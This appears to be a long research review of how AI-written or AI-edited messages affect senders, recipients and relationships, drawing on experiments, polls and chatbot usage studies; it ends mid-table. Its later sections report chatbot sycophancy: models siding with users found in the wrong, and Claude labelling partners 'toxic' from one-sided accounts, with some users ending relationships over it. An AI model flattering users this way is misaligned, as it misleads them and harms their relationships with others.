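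The right-hand column shows a correlation. The researchers didn't control whether participants believed their partner was using AI, and asked about it only at the end, when participants already had an opinion of the partner. As with the suspected AI help in Rubin and colleagues' studies, participants may have suspected AI use because their partner was curt, rather than thought less of the partner because they suspected it. The analysis controlled for the partner's actual AI use, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because people can be curt without using AI. In the label experiments, where researchers do control the belief, it usually lowers people's opinion of the sender. Suspicion therefore probably lowered opinions somewhat here too, but this study can't show by how much.

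Participants were also poor at guessing how much their partner used smart replies. Their guesses explained only about 5% of the variation in actual use (r = 0.22). A partner could therefore benefit from smart replies without being noticed, or be suspected of using them after typing everything.

### Where the friendly tone came from

The second experiment tested whether the tone of the suggestions changes the tone of the conversation. It had 291 new pairs, and this time both partners got the same treatment. Some pairs saw Google's smart replies, some saw only positive ones such as "I can't agree more", some saw only negative ones such as "No you are not", and the rest saw none. Software scored the emotional tone of their messages from −1 to 1.

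Conversations with negative suggestions were more negative than those with positive suggestions (d = 0.35) or Google's suggestions (d = 0.32). Conversations with Google's suggestions were not significantly more positive than those with no suggestions. When the researchers removed the messages sent by tapping a suggestion, the differences between the groups almost disappeared, so the suggestions had little effect on what people typed themselves.

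*AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) describes a similar result by Mieczkowski and colleagues, who gave people smart replies during a joint task. The suggestions were more positive than human writing, but the people who saw them did not write more positively.

Hohenstein and colleagues' first experiment gave a partly conflicting result. People whose partners tapped more smart replies wrote back more positively, even when only the messages they typed themselves were counted. At the average rate of smart-reply use, though, the shift was only about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. If friendliness spreads this way, it should also have appeared in the typed messages of the second experiment.

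### Blaming the software

An earlier study of conversations that go wrong, *AI as a moral crumple zone* (Hohenstein and Jung, 2020), had 113 students text with someone they took for another student. The partner worked for the researchers and followed a script. After five minutes of small talk, the two had ten minutes to agree on which five of nine people should get a place in a lifeboat. In some conversations the partner went along with the student's choices, and in others kept disagreeing until time ran out. Some students used WhatsApp, and the others used Google Allo, a messaging app that offered smart replies.

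After a failed conversation, students on WhatsApp gave their partner 83.5% of the responsibility, while students on Allo gave theirs 64.0%. Students took a similar share themselves on both apps (16.5% and 20.1%), so those on Allo gave about 16% to the AI. A few students who blamed the AI heavily raised that average, which falls to 7.5% without the most extreme answers. After successful conversations, students gave the AI almost none of the credit.

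A "moral crumple zone" usually means a person, such as a pilot, who takes the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash. Hohenstein and Jung suggest that the AI took blame that would otherwise have gone to the human partner.

The design may exaggerate the shift. Only the students on Allo could assign responsibility to an AI, and their shares had to add up to 100%. Listing the AI as an option would probably draw some blame to it even if it did nothing, and the partner in this experiment sent no smart replies.

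Students on Allo also trusted their partner more than those on WhatsApp did, both after successful conversations (5.76 against 4.80) and after failed ones (3.04 against 1.92). The partner's wording can't explain this, because the scripts were the same on both apps. In the larger 2023 experiment, everyone used the same app, and participants' own access to smart replies made no significant difference to how cooperative or friendly they found their partner. Some of the extra trust may therefore come from differences between Allo and WhatsApp other than smart replies.

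The shift in blame could still occur between friends. If one of John's texts sounds cold and his friend knows he uses ChatGPT, the friend may blame the software. That would fit Khadpe and colleagues' idea that AI involvement weakens bad impressions as well as good ones, though their own data on this were inconclusive.

### Language models that rewrite the message

Smart replies are a few words long, whereas a large language model can rewrite a whole message during the conversation. Argyle, Bail and colleagues tested this in October 2022 with 1,574 people, pairing supporters of gun regulation in the United States with opponents (*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, 2023). In some pairs, one person had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. On every other turn, the assistant held back that person's message and offered three rewordings. These restated the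 other side's point, acknowledged that it was a legitimate view, or made the message more polite. The writer could send one, edit it or keep the original.

Writers accepted about two thirds of the 2,742 suggestions. Participants in these chats reported better conversations and were more willing to respect their opponents' views, although their own opinions on guns did not shift systematically. The person without the assistant, who read the reworded messages, benefited most. As with smart replies, better wording improved the reader's view of the sender. Only 44% of participants were in chats that reached their full intended length, so the evidence on repeated rewording comes from a smaller group.

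*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025) tested whether people keep chatting with those they disagree with. In 80 online sessions, 711 strangers discussed a divisive political topic in small chat rooms over four three-minute rounds and could move to another room. One kind of AI assistance suggested messages based on the writer's own position, and another also used the views of the others in the room.

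With the first kind, people remained about as sorted by opinion as before. With the second, the rooms became more mixed, even though many participants used few or none of the suggestions. Huq and colleagues attribute this to a friendlier tone, which helped mixed groups stay together. When they told people to write this way without AI, they detected no such effect. If the result carries over to private messages, a chatbot given only John's side of the quarrel would help him less than one also given his friend's angry text.

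### Couples and friends

*SpeakSoftly* (Chan, Lan and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies to test AI help on real couples. The researchers built a chat app that checks each message for signs of verbal aggression, such as accusations and commands, before sending it. If it finds any, it holds the message and shows the writer a private pop-up. In one mode the pop-up contains only a warning. In the other two it also suggests a gentler version, in either a neutral or a warm tone. The writer can use the suggestion, change it or send the original.

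The researchers recruited couples who often had hostile arguments by text, and analysed answers from 31 people, whose relationships had lasted 2.6 years on average. Over eight days, each couple had four 16-minute arguments about real disagreements of moderate seriousness, one without help, one with only a warning, and one with each of two kinds of suggestion. After each argument, participants rated how it had changed their relationship. The median was 5.67 out of 7 with either kind of suggestion, and 5.00 with the warning alone or no help. The gap is modest, and participants knew they were testing a tool meant to help them.

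Couples then used the app for four weeks during arguments in daily life, but only seven couples completed this part, and they could keep any quarrel they thought too private off the app. Chan and colleagues therefore based their statistics only on the arranged arguments. In interviews, some participants said they had no patience for long, warm suggestions during a real argument and preferred the short, neutral ones. One thought too much guidance could make couples "lose our own words, thoughts, and personality". Both partners had the app and knew what it did, so the study can't show what happens when one of them gets help in secret.

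*Individual Turing Test* (2026) tested whether people can distinguish the messages of someone they know from AI imitations. Researchers had language models imitate one volunteer's replies and asked people to pick out the real ones. Five strangers chose the best imitations at least as often as the real replies, but seven people who knew the volunteer chose the real ones most often.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) moved this test into live chat. A judge talks to two people, knowing that one is a particular friend and the other an impersonator, and has ten minutes to decide which is which. The researchers built a chatbot from ten years of one author's personal messages. Judges who knew the author picked the real person over the chatbot in 13 of 20 rounds. When the chatbot and the author's human friends competed to impersonate the author, judges picked the chatbot in 7 of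 10 rounds. Neither result differs significantly from guessing, and with 20 rounds, the true rate at which friends spot the real person could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%.

The rules also barred judges from asking about shared memories, which would have been their best evidence, and the set topics included rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. However, the judges knew that one of the two was an impostor, which John's friend would not know. A chatbot trained on John's old messages might therefore fool his friend. The plain ChatGPT apology in his name would be easier to spot, since it wasn't based on how he writes.

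### A history and a future

Most people in the live experiments were strangers doing a paid task. Strangers are useful for testing how AI wording affects an unsuspecting reader, since they have little else to judge the sender by. But a cheerful "Sounds great!" that pleases a stranger might puzzle a friend who knows the sender never writes like that. Two workers listing changes to Mechanical Turk also have little reason to care whether the other means "I like it". They need never speak again after the seven minutes are over, so their ratings can't show how someone would react to learning three months later that the other person had used AI.

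No study seems to have followed friends or couples for months while one or both used AI to write their messages to each other. Controlled studies of how people use AI over time typically last only weeks, according to the review *Long-term Measurements* (2026). One of the larger studies, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), randomly divided 1,400 US adults into four groups, three of which had 12 conversations about personal advice with a chatbot over three weeks. It shows that researchers can run an experiment lasting weeks with many people, but its participants talked to an AI rather than using one to write to somebody else.

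The only evidence on longer-term effects comes from people's recollections. About half of the people interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* said that AI advice on communication had little or no effect on their relationships, and the rest said that it had helped. One interviewee, Lisa, didn't think it had made her relationship better, "but at least it hasn't made it worse." The interviewees could report only their own side, and they might not have known if a friend had lost interest.

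A long experiment on couples would also run into a problem with consent. Both partners would have to agree to take part, so a wife would know that software might be writing some of her husband's texts, and Zhu and Molnar found that this possibility alone makes people more critical. Researchers could give both partners the tool openly, as Chan and colleagues did, but that would not test secret ghostwriting. If couples stop thinking about the software after a few weeks, the later months of such a study would come closest to ordinary life.

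## What happens to the sender's own words and feelings

Having ChatGPT write his apology to a friend could change how John comes across, how he feels about the message, and whether he is still as ready to apologise, even if the friend never finds out.

### A friendlier and more uniform voice

The largest study of how AI affects a writer's voice, *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, looked at political opinions rather than personal messages. Its experiments included 2,939 British writers and 11,091 readers, and the readers got no hint that AI might have been involved.

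In the main experiment, each writer considered three propositions, such as making COVID-19 vaccination compulsory in the UK. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another paragraph from the rating, the bullet points or the writer's paragraph, and the writer edited it until it reflected their opinion.

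When AI had helped people write, readers rated the same people as friendlier (+4.5 on a 100-point scale), more optimistic (+9.6), more confident (+7.8), less angry (−3.7), clearer (+9.5) and far more informative (+23.4). Readers also judged writers less accurately when AI had helped, as measured against the writers' own answers to the same questions. This suggests that the AI did more than bring out what the writers meant.

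Writers also sounded more alike with AI. Ratings of the AI-assisted paragraphs varied less than ratings of the unaided ones on 22 of the 29 attributes, partly because AI changed the weakest writing most. Confidence ratings rose about 18 points with AI for people whose own paragraphs sounded among the least confident, but fewer than 3 points for those who already sounded very confident.

How much the AI changed readers' impressions depended on what the writer had given it. The figures below are averages across the 20 attributes that readers rated on a 100-point scale.

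| What the AI received | Average change in readers' impressions |
|---|---|
| Only the agreement rating | 10.5 points |
| The bullet points | 10.2 points |
| The full paragraph, with a request to improve it | 6.0 points |
| The full paragraph, with a request to rewrite it | 4.8 points |

Writers kept hardly more of their own voice when they supplied bullet points than when they supplied only a number. Supplying a full draft roughly halved the change. If these results hold for private messages, a sender who types a few notes and asks for an apology keeps some of the content but very little of the voice.

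### Why writers let it through

Writers could have corrected all this, but they edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, and most edits were small. When asked which version they would use to explain their opinion to someone, they chose the AI's in 63% of cases and their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. They had already written their own paragraph, so they can't have chosen the AI's to save effort. In about a third of all cases, the writer said the AI's paragraph reflected their opinion better than their own did.

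Yet writers disliked many of these changes when the researchers described them. They were happy for AI to make them seem clearer, but generally objected to it altering how others saw their emotions, background or political opinions. To test whether writers hadn't noticed the changes, the researchers showed a new group pop-up warnings, for example that AI tends to make opinions sound more extreme. The warnings appeared before the writers edited the AI text and again before they chose a version, but had no reliable effect on their editing or their choice.

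Telling the AI to preserve the writer's stance did not reliably help. Without the instruction, AI made writers' opinions seem 7.4 points more extreme, and with it 6.2 points, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.08). A better method was to have the AI write several versions and use the one that a specially trained model predicted would distort the writer's stance least. This roughly halved the effect, but writers then preferred the AI text only 49% of the time, down from 59%, probably because reducing a change they disliked also reduced ones they liked, so they sounded less confident and less clear.

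### From political opinions to apologies

The researchers caution that interpersonal writing may show different patterns. The friendly, upbeat tone probably carries over, since they attribute it to training that favours answers people rate highly, and that training isn't specific to politics. All three models also shifted impressions in broadly the same direction, but they date from 2025 and newer ones may behave differently.

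Whether AI's friendlier, more optimistic tone does any harm depends on the message. A slightly friendlier apology is unlikely to upset anybody, but optimism can grate in a condolence letter. A woman who asks AI to help her tell a friend how angry she is may leave the friend thinking the matter is minor. In a love letter, the bigger problem is that AI makes people's writing more alike, when the letter is partly meant to be something only one person could have written. AI would also change the letters of halting writers most, and their partners may know and like the way they write.

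It is harder to say whether people would edit personal messages more carefully. The researchers expect people to check the text more closely when the stakes are higher, and an apology to a close friend matters more than an opinion written for a survey. But the writers in the study had just written their own paragraph and could compare the two versions. John typed only one line, so he has no draft of his own to compare with ChatGPT's apology and is less likely to notice that it sounds more cheerful or more certain than he is.

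Senders also have an incentive not to examine how AI changes the impression they give, because the change can benefit them. In a further experiment, 802 readers played a trust game in which they could send the author of a paragraph up to 20p of real money. They sent AI-assisted writers 1.56p more on average than unaided ones. The advantage was 2.49p where AI had changed the impression of the writer most and 0.58p where it had changed it least. Strangers may never get to test a flattering impression, but a wife can compare her husband's unusually eloquent messages with how he talks at home.

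### Whose message it is

People can approve a text without feeling that they wrote it. In July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, asked 30 people to produce four postcards to a friend, as if they were visiting New York. Participants wrote one postcard themselves and used GPT-3 texts for the other three, editing up to 30 words of one, choosing another from three options, and accepting the last as it was. They then posted the cards on a website and filled in the author's name.

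Participants mostly felt that the AI-written cards belonged to the AI rather than to them. Editing a card or choosing one from three did not significantly change this. Yet for each kind of AI-written card, only six or seven of the 30 participants mentioned AI when they named the author. Draxler and colleagues call this mismatch the AI ghostwriter effect.

Half the participants received cards from a model trained on samples of their own writing. The cards matched their style better, but these participants did not feel significantly more like the owners than the others did. The groups were too small to rule out a modest difference, but the result suggests that John might not feel that he had written a message even if the chatbot had been trained on his old ones.

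A second study, with 96 people, compared an AI ghostwriter with a supposedly human one. Participants were more likely to feel that the text belonged to the ghostwriter when it was presented as human, and the gap between whose text they felt it was and whose name they put on it was also larger in that case. So people hid help in much the same way whether it came from software or from a person.

Participants in the first study disagreed about whether labelling AI text should be compulsory. Seventeen thought it should not be, and one of them expected that recipients "would feel offended" to learn that the sender couldn't be bothered to write. Thirteen thought it should be, and one said that leaving the label off "feels a bit like cheating". However, none of them was describing a real trip to a real friend, so no recipient was actually deceived.

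### Guilt

In *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous* (2026), Givi, Kirk and Hass describe five experiments in which hundreds of people imagined using generative AI to write appreciation emails, birthday cards, love letters and other messages to loved ones. For every kind of message, people felt guiltier about using AI than about writing it themselves.

The researchers then varied the situation to find out where the guilt came from.

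| Imagined situation | Guilt |
|---|---|
| A greeting card with a printed verse | None |
| A friend secretly writes the message | As much as with AI |
| An AI-written message that the sender never delivers | Less |
| An AI-written message to an acquaintance rather than a close friend | Less |

A printed card saves the sender as much effort as a chatbot does, so saved effort can't be the main source of the guilt. A friend's secret help involves no machine, so AI as such can't be the cause. AI and a friend's secret help both lead the recipient to credit the sender with words that somebody or something else wrote. In her doctoral dissertation, *Greed, Guilt, and Generative AI*, Hass (2026) also attributes the guilt to a sense of dishonesty. She told ABC News that participants who had used AI before felt just as guilty as those who hadn't, so familiarity with the tools apparently doesn't reduce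 the guilt.

If dishonesty is the cause, telling the recipient should relieve the sender's guilt. But in the experiments by Claessens and colleagues, people judged senders harshly even when they were open about using AI. Senders seem to worry about the deception, while the people judging them also mind the missing effort and doubt that the words are the sender's own. A husband who tells his wife that ChatGPT wrote her anniversary card may therefore feel that he has put things right, and be surprised when she disagrees.

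Participants in these experiments only imagined sending the messages, unlike the people who report regretting something they really sent. People can easily say they would feel guilty about an AI-written love letter, since most know that is the respectable answer. Real guilt might be weaker, or come only when the recipient replies with obvious delight. Guilt also doesn't necessarily stop people from using AI. Visitors to the confession box that ABC News describes admitted using it for a breakup text and for a letter to a girlfriend's grandmother on her 80th birthday.

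### What writing does for the writer

Writing about feelings can help the writer even if nobody reads the result. Psychologists have studied this by asking people to write about upsetting or traumatic experiences over several short sessions. A meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) cited in *Supporting Without Taking Over* found small but reliable benefits for mental and physical health.

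The exercise closest to a personal message is the gratitude letter. Regan, Walsh and Lyubomirsky (2022), in *Are Some Ways of Expressing Gratitude More Beneficial Than Others?*, randomly assigned 958 Australian adults to six groups that wrote something every day for a week. One group wrote letters to people they were grateful to, which the researchers did not ask them to send. Others wrote essays about things they were grateful for, or made gratitude lists of people, things or anything they chose. A control group described their daily activities.

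At the end of the week, the letter writers felt more grateful than the control group (5.44 against 5.11 on a seven-point scale) and more uplifted (4.65 against 4.08). They also felt more indebted (3.93 against 2.54), which was the largest difference. A week later, they still felt more grateful and more indebted, but the other gains were no longer significant. Letter writers were also more likely to drop out. At the end of the week, 107 of 167 completed the survey, against 110 of 149 in the control group, though the analysis allowed for missing answers.

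Since the letters stayed private, the gains can't have come from a recipient's thanks. They must have come from thinking about the person and putting those thoughts into words, which AI ghostwriting takes over. People who only listed those they were grateful to did not differ significantly from the control group on any of these measures. A sender who asks AI to draft a thank-you letter from notes types roughly the same kind of list, with names and reasons, so drafting this way may give the sender little of the benefit. This evidence is only suggestive, because people who were free to list anything did feel more grateful.

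Other studies of gratitude letters have mostly found similar results. *Positive expressive writing interventions, subjective health and wellbeing in non-clinical populations* reviews eleven of them. Of the ten that measured gratitude, eight found an improvement. The findings on depression were mixed.

*Supporting Without Taking Over* comes closest to testing whether AI help removes the benefit. In the study, 401 people wrote either a letter to someone they appreciated or a reflection on what they were grateful for, with one of two kinds of help from GPT-4o. In the co-writing version, the AI suggested words to continue the sentence whenever the writer paused for about a second. After one participant typed "Dear Baba, I just wanted to start off by saying", it suggested a line thanking him for always being there. In the scaffolding version, after 20 seconds without typing, the AI asked questions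 such as how a friendship had affected a hobby.

Well-being improved on most measures in all four groups. People who received suggested wording found the system easier to use and gained more in positive mood than those who received questions, which suggests that finding your own words isn't all that matters. But the more suggestions people accepted, the less they felt that the text was theirs and under their control. People who received questions had a stronger sense that a human had written the text, although some of them overlooked the questions.

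These results are inconclusive because no group wrote without AI. Participants might have felt even better writing on their own, or any pleasant task might have improved their mood. Nobody received a finished letter, and even the people with suggested wording had to begin the sentences, decide whom to thank and read each continuation as it appeared. Someone who types "write a thank-you letter to my dad" does almost none of that. Based on the private letters, my best guess is that this person also gets almost none of the benefit, but these studies didn't test that.

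AI might still help people who would otherwise write nothing. According to *Writing Technique Across Psychotherapies*, a review of writing exercises used in therapy, gratitude letters are hard to write because being grateful to someone means depending on them. Participants in the gratitude experiment valued both kinds of help in getting past such difficulties. A man who has never thanked his father probably gains more by doing so with a chatbot prompting him than by giving up.

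### Practice

People presumably get better at apologising and consoling by doing it, so having AI write these messages could also deprive them of practice. Direct evidence of this is scarce.

Volunteers on a mental health platform often came across as more empathic with AI suggestions, but that doesn't show whether they learned anything. To test that, researchers would need to take the AI away and compare the volunteers' next replies with those of volunteers who had never had it.

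The political study offers some indirect evidence. Writers rarely changed the AI's text, so they got little practice in revising. The least confident writers saw the largest change, so the people with the most to learn may have the strongest reason to leave the writing to AI. Having the AI ask questions or criticize a finished draft should give senders more practice, because they still write every sentence themselves. But they would have to choose this slower option when the same chatbot will write the whole message on request.

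### One side of the quarrel

When John asks a chatbot about the meeting, it has only his account. A friend might have been there, or might know that John always blames the committee. The chatbot can't correct his story, and it also tends towards sycophancy, agreeing with users and flattering them more than the facts justify.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

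To test how such agreement affects people, the researchers had 800 participants recall a real conflict and discuss it with an AI over eight turns. Cheng told the radio station WYSU (2026) that this could be a conversation with an ex or a friend that had led to mixed feelings or misunderstandings. Half the participants talked to a model set up to endorse their actions about as often as commercial chatbots do, and half to a model set up not to.

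Participants who talked to the agreeable model were more convinced that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship by apologising, trying to improve things or changing their own behaviour. In their letters to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those whose AI had disagreed with them. The analysis of the letters was exploratory, not one of the main tests.

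One possible reason is that the agreeable replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. Participants still rated these replies as better, trusted the model more and were more likely to say they would return to it. Some described it as objective or fair. In a separate experiment with imagined conflicts, telling people that the advice came from an AI made them rate it lower but did not make it less persuasive.

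The experiments compared an AI that agreed with people to one that disapproved, with no group that received neutral advice or no advice. Part of the gap between 50% and 75% may therefore exist because the critical AI prompted apologies that people would not otherwise have made. Cheng and colleagues also asked participants for fairly minor and ambiguous conflicts, to avoid distressing anyone, and people may hold firmer views about a serious betrayal.

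A later experiment on AI advice in general is more reassuring. Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave AI advice to 1,500 people facing 30 kinds of decision, some of them moral. The AI was measurably sycophantic and offered more reasons for whatever the person already leaned towards. Even so, its advice moved people away from their initial leanings on average, apparently because it was also informative. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened this effect.

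The two results are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering adviser with a critical one, whereas Schwardmann measured whether ordinary AI advice pushes people further towards what they already thought. Quarrels may also be harder for a chatbot to advise on than most of the decisions Schwardmann studied. A chatbot can give someone new information about an investment, but its only information about the fair is what John has typed.

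A chatbot's sycophancy could also make senders less sorry while its friendly tone makes their apologies kinder. Suppose John complains that his friend accepted every one of his changes and then let him take the criticism. A sycophantic chatbot may agree that the friend was partly to blame, leaving John less sorry than before. If he then asks it to write an apology, it may produce a warm, fluent message that is kinder than the one he would have written himself.

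## Surveys, usage records and public incidents

In most of the experiments, researchers supplied the quarrel, the message and the chatbot, so the results can't show how often people have AI write to friends and family, or how it usually turns out. Polls, records of chatbot conversations and news reports come from ordinary life, but they are poor at showing cause and effect, and each is incomplete. Pollsters rely on what people remember and admit. AI companies can see what a user asked for, but rarely what the user did with the reply. Journalists hear mostly about cases that went badly.

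### Polls

Estimates of how many people use AI for messages range from about one in ten to nearly one in two, mainly because pollsters survey different groups and ask different questions. In Verasight's *At home, people mostly use AI for writing and recommendations* (2025), 45% of 993 people said they used AI in their personal lives to write or edit personal messages, emails or social media posts, and only 10% said they did not use it in their personal lives at all. In YouGov's April 2026 poll of US adults, 31% never used AI tools, so Verasight probably asked its question only of people who already used AI.

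| Poll | What people said they used AI for | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, summer 2025 | Writing or editing personal messages, emails or social media posts | 45% |
| Zhu and Molnar's participants, late 2024 | Writing or editing a message to someone in the past two weeks | 46% |
| YouGov, US adults, April 2026 | Writing an email to someone, ever | 20% |
| Britons, as reported by TechRadar | Writing Christmas cards, ever | 1 in 8 |

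None of these pollsters asked about apologies, condolences or love letters. In the first three figures, an email to a landlord counts the same as an email to a grieving friend. Christmas cards come closest, but they are among the most routine personal messages.

AI seems to be less common in short texts, which make up most private messages. YouGov found that 85% of US adults text or use messaging apps several times a week, but that most have never used the AI features built into those apps. Those who have used them did so mainly to write, rewrite and edit texts. YouGov's figures for Britain are 11% for rewriting or editing messages this way and 11% for getting help with a draft. These questions don't cover people who, like John, copy a text out of ChatGPT.

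A growing share of US adults use AI to help them write. According to YouGov's *Writing and AI* (2025), 60% never did so in August 2025 and 12% did so at least weekly. By April 2026 the figures were 54% and 16%, and YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* later put them at 51% and 17%.

YouGov also asked people who use AI for writing how they use it. In August 2025, 8% of them (roughly 3% of all US adults) had sent whole documents or messages that AI wrote, without editing them. In April 2026, 14% had (roughly 6% of all adults). These are the closest polling figures to a measure of full AI ghostwriting, though they include work documents. The rise is borderline statistically significant, as each poll included only about 450 AI users. A larger share of these users, 22% in April, had AI write the whole text and then edited it.

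In another 2026 survey by YouGov, 9% of Americans, and 18% of those under 30, said they had hidden how much they use AI from a partner or family member. This could include hiding hours of conversation with a chatbot, so the figure doesn't measure how many people secretly send AI-written messages. People who hide their AI use from a partner may also hide it from pollsters, so the polls could underestimate AI use.

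News stories sometimes blur the difference between talking to AI and using it to talk to other people. The News International's *Americans are revealing their AI secrets* (2026) opens with a survey by Elon University and YouGov in which 27% of American adults online said they had had significant emotional or social interactions with AI. That figure covers people who confide in a chatbot, but doesn't measure how many use one to write personal messages.

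### Records of chatbot conversations

Chatbot records don't depend on users' memory or honesty. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study of OpenAI's own product, used an automated system to sort a representative sample of conversations by topic. Around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. The share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70%.

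In about 8% of the conversations, users asked ChatGPT to produce "personal writing or communication". This is probably the best available upper limit on how often people have it write a personal message from scratch. The true share must be much lower, because the category includes help with emails and social media posts, as The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* points out. In another 10.6%, users asked it to edit or critique a text. Many of those texts were surely work documents, but some must have been personal messages that the sender had already drafted. Those senders probably kept more of their own voice than people who gave ChatGPT only a prompt.

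A further 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, according to United Nations University. John's conversation could fall into either category. The system might classify it as relationships if he began by complaining about his friend, but would classify it as personal writing if he just asked ChatGPT to write an apology.

ChatGPT users send over 2.5 billion messages a day, and 8% of that is 200 million. If one in twenty of those (an invented figure) concerned a text to a friend or relative, that would be 10 million a day. The number of texts could be lower, because someone might send ChatGPT six messages while working on one birthday greeting.

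A more recent paper with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), analysed 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Most use was personal in all four countries. Over three years, conversations in which the user discloses something personal and makes a concrete request grew to at least a fifth of all use, while the share in which people delegated a task did not grow.

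A man who explains that he has fallen out with his brother and asks for a text to send him fits that description, but so does a woman who describes her diabetes and asks for a recipe. The finding therefore shows that people increasingly bring their private lives to ChatGPT, but not that they increasingly have it write to their families. People who donate their conversations may also be unusually relaxed about privacy.

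OpenAI's figures for self-expression are small by comparison, partly because its definition differs. In OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), "expressing" covers only messages that share views or feelings without seeking information or action. John's request for an apology would count as "doing", however upset he was. OpenAI updated the data in October 2026 to cover use up to September, but the page breaks the data down only by broad topics such as writing, so it has no newer figure for personal messages.

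### Messages that people regretted

The best evidence on what happens after people send AI-written messages comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for what they call disempowerment, where a conversation leaves people with false beliefs, with value judgments that aren't really theirs, or acting against their own values.

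To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of risk. The system then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group. Quoted phrases in these summaries illustrate what users said and are not their exact words.

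One risk arises when a user largely hands over to AI an action that depends on their values. In the 13,172 conversations where this risk was moderate or severe, the most common pattern was Claude supplying a complete script, and the most common subject was personal relationships. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote ready-to-send romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, with emojis and advice such as waiting three or four hours before replying. The users appeared to send the messages with little or no change, then came back to ask what to say next.

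These users relied on AI for much more than John's single apology. A woman who texts one of them for a month gets to know Claude's idea of a charming reply and its sense of timing. If they meet, the man has to talk to her without Claude's help. Sharma and colleagues say these users did not develop an ability to communicate for themselves, but transcripts are weak evidence for that because they leave out the conversations the users had without Claude.

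The researchers found about 50 cases in which people sent love interests, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and often came back regretting it. The summary includes phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some of these messages led to rejection, blocking or worse quarrels.

The researchers estimate that 0.018% of all conversations, about one in 5,600, contained signs that a user had acted against their own values in this way. They treat this as a lower bound because they could detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation and expressed it. Someone whose relationship ended over a ghostwritten text has little reason to go back and tell Claude.

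The figure also does not measure the risk of regretting an AI-written message, because it is a share of all conversations, about 40% of which were about software. Calculating that risk would require knowing how many AI-written personal messages Claude's users sent that week, which nobody knows. Fifty regrets would be 1% of 5,000 messages but 10% of 500.

People also regret messages they wrote themselves, especially after a rejection, and Claude may have been a convenient thing to blame. But "It wasn't me" is more specific than general regret, and it is close to Battisti's objection to ghostwritten apologies. Many of these users had followed advice about strategy as well as wording, so their regret can't all be about using words that weren't their own.

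The ratings are fairly rough. The large model's rating was within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts rating a "mild" case "moderate" as agreement. The percentages are therefore less certain than their narrow margins of error suggest. There is little doubt that the pattern exists, and a company has little reason to exaggerate this kind of fault in its own product.

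Two other results match the laboratory findings on sycophancy. Claude often confidently judged partners it knew only from the user's account, using labels such as "toxic" or "narcissistic", and some users ended relationships based on these judgments. Users were also more likely than usual to give a thumbs-up to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment. They may have done so before seeing how the other person responded.

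### What people find acceptable

Recipients' reactions depend partly on what they think other people do and should do. In *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*, Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023) asked representative samples of the public about AI tools that alter a person's text, voice or video. The 477 British participants rated, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it would be to use each of six such tools openly and secretly. Open use averaged 3.41 and secret use 2.72.

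In the second study, 765 Americans each rated either open or secret use, without seeing the other. On a scale from 0 to 100, open use scored 56.9 and secret use 53.6, a gap that chance could explain (p = 0.07). So people agree that openness is better when a question reminds them of the alternative, but hardly give credit for it otherwise. A wife who reads a message with the note "ChatGPT helped me with this" also has no secret use to compare it with, which may be part of why disclosure earned so little goodwill in the label experiments.

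Participants also thought that others were much more likely than themselves to use these tools, by 71 to 40 in the American study. If everyone in a representative sample judged both correctly, the two averages would be about the same. Purcell and colleagues conclude that people overestimate how much others use the tools, but people may have been wrong about themselves. According to Setionago, the researchers collected the data in 2021 and 2022, when few people had used a chatbot that could write a decent letter. Some people who thought they would never use one probably do now.

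The conflict with Zhu and Molnar's results is also smaller than it looks. Purcell and colleagues asked how likely "others" were to use AI tools in the future, without saying whether that meant friends or strangers, whereas Zhu and Molnar asked what share of people had already used one.

Purcell and colleagues' third claim is that people expect others to use AI irresponsibly. They base it on how closely expected use followed acceptability. When a tool scored 10 points higher for acceptability, participants rated their own likely use about 8 points higher, but other people's only about 3 points higher.

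One reading is that people expect others to ignore what is right. A more ordinary explanation is that people know their own standards and plans, but one person's opinion of a tool is a poor guide to what millions of strangers will do with it. The averages are somewhat better evidence for the first reading. Participants expected others to use the tools more than they themselves approved of (71 against 58), and expected their own use to be lower than they approved of (40 against 53).

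These ratings covered a whole class of tools, whereas Wei and colleagues asked about particular acts between friends. They had 114 US adults each rate three acts from a set of 25. Participants rated whether it would be inappropriate and bothersome for a close friend to use an AI system for the act, or to get help with it from people in an online community such as Reddit. Scores ran from 1 (no objection) to 7 (strong objection).

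| What the friend does | Objection to AI help | Objection to help from people online |
|---|---|---|
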